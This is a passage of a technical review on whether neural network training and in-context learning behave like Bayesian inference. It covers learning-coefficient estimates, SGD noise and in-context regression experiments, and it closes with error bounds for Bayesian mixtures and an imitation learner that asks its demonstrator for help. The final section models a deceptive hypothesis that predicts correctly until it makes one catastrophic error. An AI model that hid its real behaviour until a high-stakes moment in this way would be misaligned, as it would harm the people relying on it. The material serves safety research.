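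The formula is a theorem about Bayesian inference under technical conditions, which in its standard form include realizability. It does not establish that SGD behaves the same way. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to the stages of SGD training as conjectural.

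*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) offers one possible mechanism, based on how Langevin dynamics moves among weights that all have zero loss. In an example with two weights, the loss is u⁴ × w². This is zero along the lines u = 0 and w = 0, but the valley around u = 0 is wider, with λ = 1/4 compared with 1/2 for the other. The analysis suggests that a process starting in the narrow valley drifts along its floor to the wide one and stays there. Larsson derives similar behaviour for a very general class of losses, as the candidate limit of the process when the learning rate becomes small, but does not prove that the process converges to that limit. The result also assumes noise of equal size in all directions, which ordinary SGD lacks.

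### Measurements on language models

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate it. They move the trained weights around with Langevin-type noise, using a spring-like term to pull them back towards where they started, and record the average rise in loss. They then multiply that rise by n ÷ log n to get the estimate. If a network has a lot of redundancy, its weights can move far without raising the loss much.

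Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested such estimators on deep linear networks, whose true λ is known. Samplers recovered useful local information in networks of up to about 100 million weights. The paper also explains why researchers sample locally. Existing proofs that Langevin samplers cover a whole posterior require the slope of the loss to grow in a controlled way, and even deep linear networks violate that condition.

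In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient λ for language models with up to 6.9 billion weights from the Pythia family, a set of open models with published training checkpoints. Since the true values are unknown, they compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a larger estimated λ were generally harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training. They also proved that λ × log n is, to leading order, the extra length of a code that first describes a network and then uses it to describe the data, so the agreement is roughly what the theory predicts.

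*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied related sampling to a slightly larger network, a reward model (which scores answers) built on the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2. It estimated susceptibility rather than λ. Susceptibility is how the local posterior responds to changes in the data.

It is uncertain how far to trust the figures at this scale. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that with the usual settings the sampler moves each weight by several times its own size and changes what the model predicts. A stronger spring prevents this, but then the samples reflect little except the spring. They instead used a sampler that stays where predictions change little, and applied it to Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints. Parts of the network where the loss became more sharply curved also tended to become more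 important for matching brackets, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, though most of that correlation came from a trend common to the whole model.

All these measurements describe the region around a network that SGD had already found. They do not estimate how often SGD would find it, so they do not compare P_SGD with P_B for any language model. That comparison would require training thousands of copies of a model and having a way to decide when two of them count as the same.

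*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer, because it used the local posterior to predict something about training. The researchers trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate grids in which the filled cells form an unbroken path from bottom to top. Samples from around the trained weights suggested that the model would learn this rule more effectively from sparser grids. It did learn the rule faster when they retrained it on sparser grids. So the local posterior can carry information about how SGD learns, at least in this case, even if SGD does not sample from it.

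### Noise with a structure of its own

Langevin dynamics samples the posterior because its noise has the same strength in every direction. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that noise from batches can lead to a very different result. In a network with two weights that outputs u × w × x, where the right answer is x plus random error, any pair with u × w = 1 is equally good, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). Gradient descent without noise keeps the difference u² − w² at its starting value. Langevin noise without a prior makes the difference wander without limit. Under SGD, the difference shrinks exponentially to zero, so the weights end up equal in size.

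The cause is a symmetry in which doubling u and halving w leaves the output unchanged, and batch noise cannot move the weights freely in that direction. The same symmetry exists in any network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, input), and often between the key and query matrices in a transformer's attention layers. It therefore affects language models too, although Ziyin and colleagues illustrate the result with experiments on small networks and synthetic data.

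In the two-weight case, if training runs long enough, SGD ends on the lines where u and w have equal size, which have zero area. A posterior with an ordinary prior spreads over the whole plane and gives those lines zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from SGD's final distribution to the posterior is therefore infinite, even if the noise is very weak. In this case, it is false that training picks weights as a Bayesian posterior would.

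This example doesn't contradict the view as a claim about functions, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. Mingard and colleagues compared functions, and the training sense is also defined by how a network predicts. But Ziyin and colleagues also solved for the long-run behaviour of a deep linear network and found that SGD can lose the ability to reach some solutions. The result depends on where training began, whereas an exact posterior doesn't depend on a starting point.

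Another reply is that real training runs stop well before SGD reaches its long-run distribution. This weakens the objection and the supporting argument from Langevin dynamics about equally, because both describe training after a very long time. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs at the first error-free pass, so they prefer the argument about basin sizes.

### A dispute over sampled posteriors

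If networks sampled from the posterior generalise differently from networks trained by SGD, then SGD does not sample from the posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posterior of modern classifiers directly, using hundreds of Google's specialised processors. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, moves through the weight space like a ball rolling over the loss surface with occasional random kicks, and it samples the true posterior if given unlimited time. Under some conditions, ensembles of the sampled networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD.

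In the post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, the AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq disputes the paper's claim to have sampled the posterior. Bushnaq holds, as Mingard and colleagues do, that networks generalise well because simple functions take up a much larger volume of weight space. On that view SGD should do no better than exact Bayesian updating, so Bushnaq suspects that the sampler was at fault.

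The disagreement concerns a diagnostic called R̂ (R-hat), which compares the variation across several chains of samples, started from different points, with the variation within each chain. A ratio near 1 suggests that the chains have explored the same regions. For predictions, about 91% of the values on the image set CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on IMDb reviews had an R̂ below 1.1. For individual weights, most values were also small, but some were very large, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged that the chains did not mix perfectly in weight space. Bushnaq argues that mixing in weight space matters most, because the posterior gives each function a share according to its volume there. Chains that move quickly between basins could agree on their predictions and still spend too much time in small basins, whose functions generalise badly.

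Large values of R̂ for weights are weaker evidence of poor sampling than they seem. Swapping two neurons, together with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so every good network has an enormous number of equivalent copies. A chain that stays near one copy would look badly mixed in weight space but could still give correct predictions. The diagnostic does not show whether the chains spent too long in small basins.

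A reanalysis of the same samples in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) gives Bushnaq's doubts better support. It compared the chains' accuracy on deliberately corrupted images. On some corruptions, accuracy differed between chains by up to 8%, much more than it varied within any one chain, and one chain did worse than the other two on every corruption tried. Chains that had all covered the posterior would not differ like this. These differences are in the chains' predictions, where the original diagnostic had looked reassuring.

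Bushnaq's premise also needs a qualification. Exact Bayesian prediction is the best possible on average when the truth is drawn from the prior. Nobody has established that random network weights are the right prior for photographs or film reviews, and with a wrong prior SGD could do better. In Mingard and colleagues' ionosphere experiment, Adam averaged 4.59% errors and the Gaussian-process posterior 5.41%. This result proves little because the dataset was small and the posterior approximate, but it does not fit a rule that the optimiser never predicts better than the posterior. The dispute leaves researchers without a trustworthy sample from the posterior of a realistic network, even for classifiers, so they have no direct test of the training sense at that scale.

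### Runs that get stuck

A posterior assigns weight to every basin, however far apart they are, but SGD has to move between basins and may not reach a given one. Grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training, is a clear example of SGD reaching a solution late. Cullen and colleagues studied it in small two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime number, where SGD reaches a memorising solution before a generalising one. They calculated that the memorising solution has a higher λ, so the posterior favours the generalising one when their losses are comparable and there is enough data.

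The training set stays fixed during the run, so the posterior does too, and only the network changes. Stopping the run early would give a network from a basin that the posterior disfavours. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat which basin the posterior prefers and when SGD moves there as separate questions, and answer the second by experiment.

Other training runs never reach the networks that the posterior favors. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) develops a Bayesian theory of a transformer's attention layer, which controls how much each position in a text draws on every other. The task was to copy the preceding token in sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five. Language models need this operation to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The theory gives the MAP attention pattern for any number of training sequences, and nearly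 all the posterior lies close to that pattern in the limit the researchers study.

With softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, the theory predicts that a network will attend to all positions equally when trained on fewer than about 300 sequences and will switch abruptly to copying above that number. Networks trained with Adam did this, and all of them reached the best solution. With linear attention, a simplified version that theorists often study, the ten networks trained at each data size fell into two groups, one of which got stuck at a higher loss. Lavie and colleagues left out the stuck runs before comparing Adam with the theory. They selected runs by loss alone, so the selection did not guarantee a match with the theory.

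Lavie and colleagues justify leaving out the stuck runs by arguing that the noise in a true posterior sampler would eventually free them, whereas training without noise can stay in a poor basin for ever. That is a sound reason to exclude the runs from a test of what the posterior predicts. It does less to support the training sense, which is about how often training ends at each network, because stuck runs are also places where training ends. The softmax result is more favourable and closer to real language models, though it comes from a single layer and a very simple task. They could recognise the stuck runs because they had ten runs to compare. A company that trains one large language model has no such comparison, so a loss that is somewhat too high would be hard to spot.

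## The view that both are levels of one Bayesian account

Several research groups have proposed that the two senses describe one process at two levels. At the inner level, a trained network averages over tasks given a prompt, starting from some prior. Training determines that prior at the outer level. A network that has memorised its training tasks and a network that can handle any task of the same kind may both be exact Bayesian predictors in context. The outer level is meant to explain why training produces one and not the other.

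*Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly divides an ideal predictor's error into two parts. One part comes from learning how tasks are distributed across sequences, and the other from working out the current task within a sequence. Most of the evidence for the joined view comes from small transformers trained on linear regression, where researchers can write down exactly what each prior implies.

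### Two priors for one regression problem

A task in these experiments is a list of numbers t, usually eight, and each input x is a list of random numbers of the same length. The output y is t·x (the sum of the products of matching numbers) plus random noise with variance σ². Before training, the researchers draw M tasks from a bell curve centred on zero. They build each training sequence from one of these tasks, with new inputs and new noise each time. The network reads pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the output for the next input.

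A Bayesian predictor for this problem needs a prior over t. One option gives each of the M training tasks a weight of 1/M and every other task zero. Researchers call the resulting predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. Its estimate of the task is

t̂ = Σ pᵢ tᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − tᵢ·xⱼ)² ÷ 2σ²)

The first sum runs over the M training tasks and the second over the examples in the context, so pᵢ is the posterior weight of task i. The other option is to use the bell curve itself as the prior, which gives ridge regression:

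t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X has one row per input, Y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a penalty that shrinks the estimate towards zero and has less effect as examples accumulate. Both predictors then forecast t̂·x for the new input. They apply the same rule to the same context and differ only in their prior.

The prior can change the estimate a lot. Suppose each task is a single slope, the training tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context contains one example with x = 1 and y = 0.4. dMMSE puts 96% of its weight on the slope 1 and estimates 0.92, while ridge estimates 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32. After ten identical examples, dMMSE estimates 1.00 and ridge 0.39. If the true slope is 0.4, dMMSE will not converge to it, because its prior gives that slope zero weight. Ridge does worse when the slope can only be 1 or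 −1, because its prior also allows other slopes.

For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible average error on the training distribution, by the squared-error version of the earlier log-loss calculation. A network that behaves like ridge has therefore not reached that minimum.

### A result first read as non-Bayesian

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that transformers trained on enough tasks do not match dMMSE, the Bayes-optimal predictor for their training tasks. They trained eight-layer networks on different numbers of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched dMMSE and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and solved new tasks much better than dMMSE could.

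When M was below a threshold that lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same M tasks moved the network towards dMMSE. Above the threshold, more sequences moved it closer to ridge, which is surprising because they contain more information about which tasks exist. Raventós and colleagues considered whether the network simply remembered its tasks imprecisely. They replaced each point in dMMSE's prior with a small bell curve and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this smoothed predictor.

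They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning, and they called the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian. That label depends on holding the prior fixed. Ridge regression is an exact Bayesian predictor if the prior is the normal distribution from which the tasks were drawn, so the result counts against one particular prior, not against averaging over tasks. This leaves open why training should lead to a prior that the training data do not quite support.

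### Why ridge appears first and then fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for the answer in how the networks change during training. They trained copies of a 2-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights, each on a different number of tasks M, from 1 to 32,768, and one more on unlimited tasks. Each run lasted 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences.

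By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge. In the runs with 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards ridge's error and then rose to dMMSE's. With 128 tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest at step 14,700, less than a tenth of the way through the run. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had noticed this pattern in 2024, and Carroll and colleagues named it transient ridge.

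Their explanation uses the trade-off in singular learning theory between a network's loss and its local learning coefficient λ. With very few tasks, dMMSE should have both a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge, so the posterior should never favour ridge. With an intermediate number, dMMSE still has the lower loss but has a higher λ because it must store the tasks. The posterior then favours ridge while data are scarce and dMMSE once there are enough data. With many tasks, dMMSE's loss is only slightly lower and its λ is much higher, so the posterior would switch to dMMSE very late.

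The comparison with a posterior is more natural here than in the grokking experiments, which reused a fixed training set. In these runs each step uses new sequences, so the amount of data grows during training and the posterior itself shifts from one solution to the other.

The measurements partly agree. The gap in loss between the two predictors shrinks as M grows. The estimated λ of the networks that ended near dMMSE rises with M, and it passes the estimate for ridge at about the values of M where transient ridge begins. But above 32 tasks the estimate stops rising, although storing more tasks should increase λ. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those networks only partly implement dMMSE.

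Since the theory does not cover SGD, Carroll and colleagues suggest only that loss and λ are main factors in some principle of training not yet worked out. Under the Bayesian theory, ridge should eventually give way to dMMSE for any finite M, but above the threshold no network left ridge during their runs. The networks might have lacked capacity or training time, or lost the ability to change, or SGD might select solutions differently from a posterior.

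In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give evidence for the capacity explanation in a related problem. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. When the number of chains was below a first threshold, the networks memorised them. Between this threshold and a second, higher one, the networks learned a rule that works for any chain and later replaced it with memorised chains. The delay before this replacement grew steeply as the number of chains approached the second threshold. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above the second threshold the network keeps the general rule indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many chains.

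They attribute the first threshold to how quickly competing circuits form inside the network. A posterior has no term for how soon SGD reaches a solution. If they are right, Bayes' rule alone can't explain the outer level, even in these small networks.

### Training as an update between two predictors

A simple calculation shows what a strict Bayesian switch would look like. Suppose the memorising predictor has a loss 0.01 nats lower per sequence, but its complexity lowers its prior weight by a factor of e^500, a cost of 500 nats. After n sequences the log odds in its favour are

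0.01 × n − 500

so it takes the lead after 50,000 sequences. The change is abrupt. At 49,000 sequences the odds are about 22,000 to one for the generalising predictor, and at 51,000 they are 22,000 to one for the memorising one. Both have at least 5% of the weight for only about 600 sequences.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formula and fitted it to transformers in three settings. The first was linear regression. In the second, the network saw balls drawn from one of M urns and had to predict the type of the next ball. The memorising predictor weighs the M urns, and the generalising one counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count. In the third, a classification task, the network saw noisy labelled items and had to label another noisy copy of one of them. It could do this from a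 memorised list of items or by copying the label of the most similar item in the context.

Their formula for the log odds of memorising after N training steps is

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on sequences from the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. To estimate them, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short program, added any data it needed, and took the smallest file that four compression programs could produce. The memorising program has to include the whole table of training tasks, so its complexity grows with M. The formula then turns the log odds into a probability p and gives the network's expected output:

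p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

The three free parameters α, β and γ depend on the setting and the network. γ sets how much evidence the early steps provide. α makes later steps count for less, because a neural network's loss falls more slowly as training continues. If α were 0.5, four times as many steps would provide only twice the evidence. With that α, γ equal to 1 and each sequence counted as a step, the switch in the example above would come after 2.5 billion sequences instead of 50,000.

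The exponent β adjusts the penalty on complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues found that without it, the formula penalises complexity much more than the transformers do and makes the transition too sharp. The example shows why a smaller penalty makes the transition less sharp. If the penalty were 5 nats instead of 500, the switch would come after 500 sequences, and each predictor would have at least 5% of the weight from about 200 sequences to 800.

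Of the two adjustments, only α departs from Bayes' rule. β selects a different prior, and a Bayesian may choose any prior. α changes how much the observations count, whereas Bayes' rule counts every independent observation in full. The fit supports a process that has the form of a Bayesian update but gives much of the data less weight than it should.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested 72 combinations of setting, context length, network width and task size, with 11 training runs for each. They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the checkpoints and kept the rest for testing. On average the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the network's outputs in regression. It agreed with the network's output 92% of the time in classification, and its rank correlation with the outputs for the urns was 0.97. The predicted weight p had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99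 with the position of the network's outputs between the two predictors.

That is a close fit for three parameters, though some choices improved it. The formula applies only after an initial period of training, once some blend of the two predictors describes the network fairly well. In three of the classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the estimated size of the generalising program by five, because compressed file size understated how hard copying a label is for the transformer.

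The formula also predicts when generalisation disappears. Setting the log odds to zero gives the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N* = (complexity cost ÷ (γ × ΔL))^(1 ÷ (1−α))

where the complexity cost is the whole of the last term in the log odds. With more tasks the cost rises and ΔL falls, so N* should grow faster than in proportion to M. In the urn experiments it did. The longest runs took 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, and in those two the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted. If ΔL comes close to zero, N* can become so large that generalisation lasts through any practical amount of training. On this account the lasting generalisation in Carroll and colleagues' runs need not reflect a limit on what the network can store.

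This disagrees with Raventós and colleagues, who had reported that above the threshold more training only brings a network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both predictors. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to ridge and dMMSE simultaneously, but approached dMMSE faster. Measuring only the distance to ridge would not reveal the approach to dMMSE.

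Other runs depart from the formula in a way that α and β do not cover. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway to the memorising predictor, although under the formula they should have reached it. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the rate took 500 steps to build up at the start of training and failed when it took 5,000, a choice that would not affect a posterior.

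### A blend of predictors, not a draw

In the formula, a single network's output is an average of the two predictors, but in the training sense, each network is like a draw from the posterior. If the posterior were split evenly between memorising and generalising networks, half of all runs would produce each kind. In the slope example, after one pair with y = 0.4, those networks would estimate 0.92 or 0.32, whereas an even blend would estimate 0.62 in every run.

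In Carroll and colleagues' study, the networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks seem to be blends of dMMSE and ridge. They ended between the two, although their loss was still falling very slowly. The study cannot show how often training reaches each kind of solution, because every run began from the same initial weights. Testing the training sense of "Bayesian" would require many runs with the same number of tasks, each from different initial weights.

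The blend is also not exactly what a strict Bayesian with two levels would compute, because such a predictor would keep revising the weight p as it read the prompt. If it started from even odds, the ten identical examples with x = 1 and y = 0.4 would lead it to favour the bell-curve prior over the prior on slopes 1 and −1 by about 390 to one, because neither memorised slope fits them well. Wurgaft and colleagues use a formula in which p depends only on training, so it is the same for every prompt. They fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks, where a prompt would seldom give such strong evidence against memorising, and they list new tasks as a case still to be modelled.

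Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the same pattern without positing two competing solutions. They replaced the transformer with kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and cannot form circuits. The dMMSE prediction, as a function of everything in the context, contains simple polynomial terms and more complicated ones. Kernel regression learns the simple terms from little data but needs a lot to learn the complicated ones. With 16 training tasks, it first learned the average task. Once it had learned the terms up to degree three, it was close to ridge, and its error on new tasks was at its lowest. Learning the later terms turned it into dMMSE. On this account, ridge is roughly dMMSE without the later terms, and a network that ends between the two has learned some of them.

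The later terms depend on details of the training task distribution other than its average and spread. Turnbull and Simon therefore predicted that transformers would memorise later if those details matched a bell curve, even with the same number of tasks. Their experiments showed a substantial delay. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could reflect such a change only through ΔL or the compressed size of the task table, so this is a good test on which the two accounts might predict different results.

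The kernel account is a rival to the two-hypothesis account, but it does not rule out a Bayesian description of training. Kernel regression gives the same prediction as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, so it also produces an average over functions rather than a single sampled function.

### Extending the account to later training

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends the single Bayesian account to the methods developers use after the main training run. It treats prompting with examples, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning as ways of approximating related posteriors.

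For prompting, Fan adopts Wakayama and Suzuki's result that the best in-context predictor is the Bayesian mixture over tasks. Fine-tuning on examples adjusts the weights to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution that produced the examples and the network's output distribution. If the examples came from the Bayesian mixture, fine-tuning would yield the closest approximation to it that the network can express.

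The reinforcement learning in question rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. The probability of an answer y under the best policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ τ) ÷ Z

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r the reward, τ the strength of the penalty, and Z a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and only the second earns a reward of 1. With τ = 0.5, the second answer's weight grows by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. The calculation has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r ÷ τ) in place of the likelihood. Statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior. The reward is something developers choose, though, and it need not be evidence about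 which answer is true.

Fan acknowledges that several steps in this account are idealised. It assumes that the examples within a task are exchangeable and that the network can approximate the mixture well. The link from prompting to the mixture also requires training to come close to the lowest possible loss. The formula for π* describes the optimum, which practical algorithms only approximate. Fan claims equivalence only for the target distributions and the general form of the updates.

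Fan's experiments on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, show how much that limit matters. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, produced almost identical update directions when the sampled answers stayed close to the reference model, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. Without that restriction, the similarity fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. Reward-weighted fine-tuning aims at the same Gibbs posterior, but its similarity with GRPO was only 0.1 to 0.2 even when the answers stayed close to the reference model. These figures cover the last two layers and three random seeds.

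Fan's posteriors are also over answers, or tasks that determine answers, and none is over networks. Fine-tuning in this account finds one network that fits a target as well as possible, which gives no information about how often different training runs would arrive at different networks. Fan's account therefore adds later stages of training to the in-context side of the joined account but does not change the training sense.

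### From two predictors to a language model

The regression experiments work because the researchers chose the tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Without knowing this, researchers cannot write down the memorising predictor for a large language model, let alone estimate its complexity by compressing it.

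Two candidates are probably too few as well. Gibson and colleagues needed four to describe transformers trained on Markov chains, because a network could memorise or generalise, and could do either using single symbols or neighbouring pairs. A large language model might memorise famous documents, use general rules for ordinary prose and do something in between for legal contracts. A formula with enough candidates to cover all this could fit the data in many more ways, so a good fit would be weaker evidence for it.

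The effect of scale is also unclear. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. If that continued, the preference for simple, general solutions would weaken as models grew. But larger models also train on more varied text, and in these experiments more varied data favoured general solutions. Nobody has measured the net effect in a large model.

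The choice of prior matters most for short prompts and unfamiliar tasks. When the context contains many examples of a training task, dMMSE and ridge make nearly the same predictions. A large model's predictions on long, familiar texts would therefore reveal little about how much weight, if any, it gives to a source absent from its training data.

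## The guarantee that limits deceptive hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture

The prior weight that a Bayesian mixture gives the true hypothesis matters for safety because it limits the mixture's total error. If that weight is w, the mixture's total log-loss exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most log(1/w). This bound holds for sequences of any length, even infinite ones, and whatever other hypotheses the mixture contains, including deceptive ones.

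### Why the total error has a cap

Let x be a whole sequence of outcomes, μ(x) the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, and ξ(x) the probability that the mixture gives it. The mixture's probability is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, namely the hypothesis's prior weight times the probability it gives to x. One of these terms is w × μ(x), and no term is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

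This is dominance. Rearranging it and taking logarithms gives

log(μ(x) ÷ ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/w)

The left-hand side is the mixture's total excess log-loss. A sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, each given the ones before it, so the log-losses at each step add up to −log ξ(x) for the mixture and −log μ(x) for the true hypothesis. The difference between these totals is log(μ(x) ÷ ξ(x)).

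*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof for every finite sequence, so the cap also holds on average. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses the cap on the average to show that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities when the true hypothesis generates the data. They converge because the total error is finite, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

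In the bag of coins, w is 1/2, so the mixture's total extra loss is capped at one bit. If the coin has a 0.9 chance of heads and lands heads twice, the mixture loses 0.85 bits more than the true rule on the first toss and 0.13 more on the second. A third head adds less than 0.02 bits, and the total never exceeds one bit no matter how many heads follow.

### A budget of 100 bits

Suppose the truth is deterministic, so the true hypothesis gives every actual outcome a probability of 1, and suppose its prior weight is 2^-100, or about one in 10^30. The true hypothesis has no log-loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most log₂(2^100) = 100 bits. Each time the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 1% or less, it loses at least log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits. Sixteen such losses would total at least 106.3 bits, so there can be at most 15, however many predictions the mixture makes.

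| Probability given to the true outcome | Minimum cost in bits | Maximum number of occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 1 | 100 |
| 10% or less | 3.32 | 30 |
| 1% or less | 6.64 | 15 |
| 0.1% or less | 9.97 | 10 |
| One in a million or less | 19.93 | 5 |

The limit of 15 can be reached. If hypotheses that together hold 99% of the remaining weight are wrong at each of 15 moments, 10^-30 of the original weight survives, just enough to include a true hypothesis with weight 2^-100.

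The error bound is this small because the mixture averages over its hypotheses. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) gives an example in which a learner that follows one hypothesis until it fails can do far worse. Each hypothesis predicts a run of ones followed by zeros forever, and each switches to zeros later than the one before. Such a learner, taking the hypotheses in order, makes an error at every switch until it reaches the true one. With 2^100 hypotheses, that could mean about 10^30 errors. A weighted vote makes at most 100, because every error removes at least half of the remaining weight. The false hypotheses behave much like deceptive ones, since each predicts correctly up to some point and then fails.

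### One grave error fits the budget

Suppose the true hypothesis has weight 2^-100, a deceptive one has weight 2^-90, and early data eliminate all the others, by which point the mixture has incurred 90 bits of loss. As long as the remaining two make identical predictions, the odds stay at 1,024 to one in favour of the deceptive one. When their predictions first differ, the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of about 0.1% and incurs another 10 bits of loss, which brings the total to the guaranteed limit of 100 bits. That outcome eliminates the deceptive hypothesis, and the mixture predicts perfectly from then on.

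This scenario is consistent with the theorem, which limits how many serious errors the mixture makes but not when it makes them. An error about the next word of a shopping list adds as many bits of loss as an equally confident error about whether a command will shut down a reactor safely. A deceptive hypothesis can therefore predict correctly in thousands of harmless cases and make its one error about the reactor.

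The post *low stakes alignment* relies on a similar bound only where the payoff from any single decision is small, so that only average performance matters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. They replace the usual sum of payoffs with the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A steady 1% risk per step, which may look acceptable in a sum, leaves a chance of about 10^-44 of avoiding catastrophe throughout 10,000 steps.

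### An imitator that asks for help

In February 2021, Michael Cohen announced an imitation learner that addresses this problem by asking its demonstrator for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes how the learner decides when to ask. The learner updates its posterior over models of the demonstrator whenever the demonstrator acts.

Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps a model in its leading set if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator then gives each possible action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead with the remaining probability.

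For example, take three models, two possible actions and α = 0.01. All three models are in the leading set.

| | Posterior weight | Probability of action A | Probability of action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | | 0 | 0.1 |

The imitator takes action B with probability 0.1 and otherwise asks. Without model 3, it would take A with probability 0.8, take B with probability 0.1, and ask with probability 0.1. Adding a model that disagrees with the others can therefore make the imitator ask more often, but it can't make any action more likely. As long as the true model is in the leading set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be.

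The guarantee also holds when a deceptive model has most of the weight. At odds of 1,024 to one, the true model still has about 0.1% of the posterior, so an α of 0.0001 keeps it in the leading set. If the true model gives the harmful action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action unaided.

The true model is unlikely ever to lose enough weight to leave the leading set. When an outcome arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by μ ÷ ξ, the ratio of the outcome's true probability to its probability under the mixture, so the inverse of the weight is multiplied by ξ ÷ μ. Averaged over outcomes drawn from the truth, that factor is the sum of μ × (ξ ÷ μ), which is at most 1. The inverse weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the leading set forever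 with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% when α is one hundredth of w.

### The main theorem and its price

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so Cohen and colleagues also limit the questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, and |A| is the number of possible actions, they prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α^-3 × (24/w + 12)

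The right-hand side, s, is finite, so questions must become rare, though they need not stop. The cube arises because an underlying theorem limits the squares of the models' disagreements on the demonstrator's actions, and the imitator sees such an action only when it asks, which adds another factor of θ.

Their main theorem concerns events, such as a client leaving or a machine breaking. Suppose an event would happen within the first t steps with probability p if the demonstrator acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true model always in the leading set, is then at most

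t²s ÷ [log(t²s ÷ 27p) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s ÷ p)^(1/3) ÷ 3)]³

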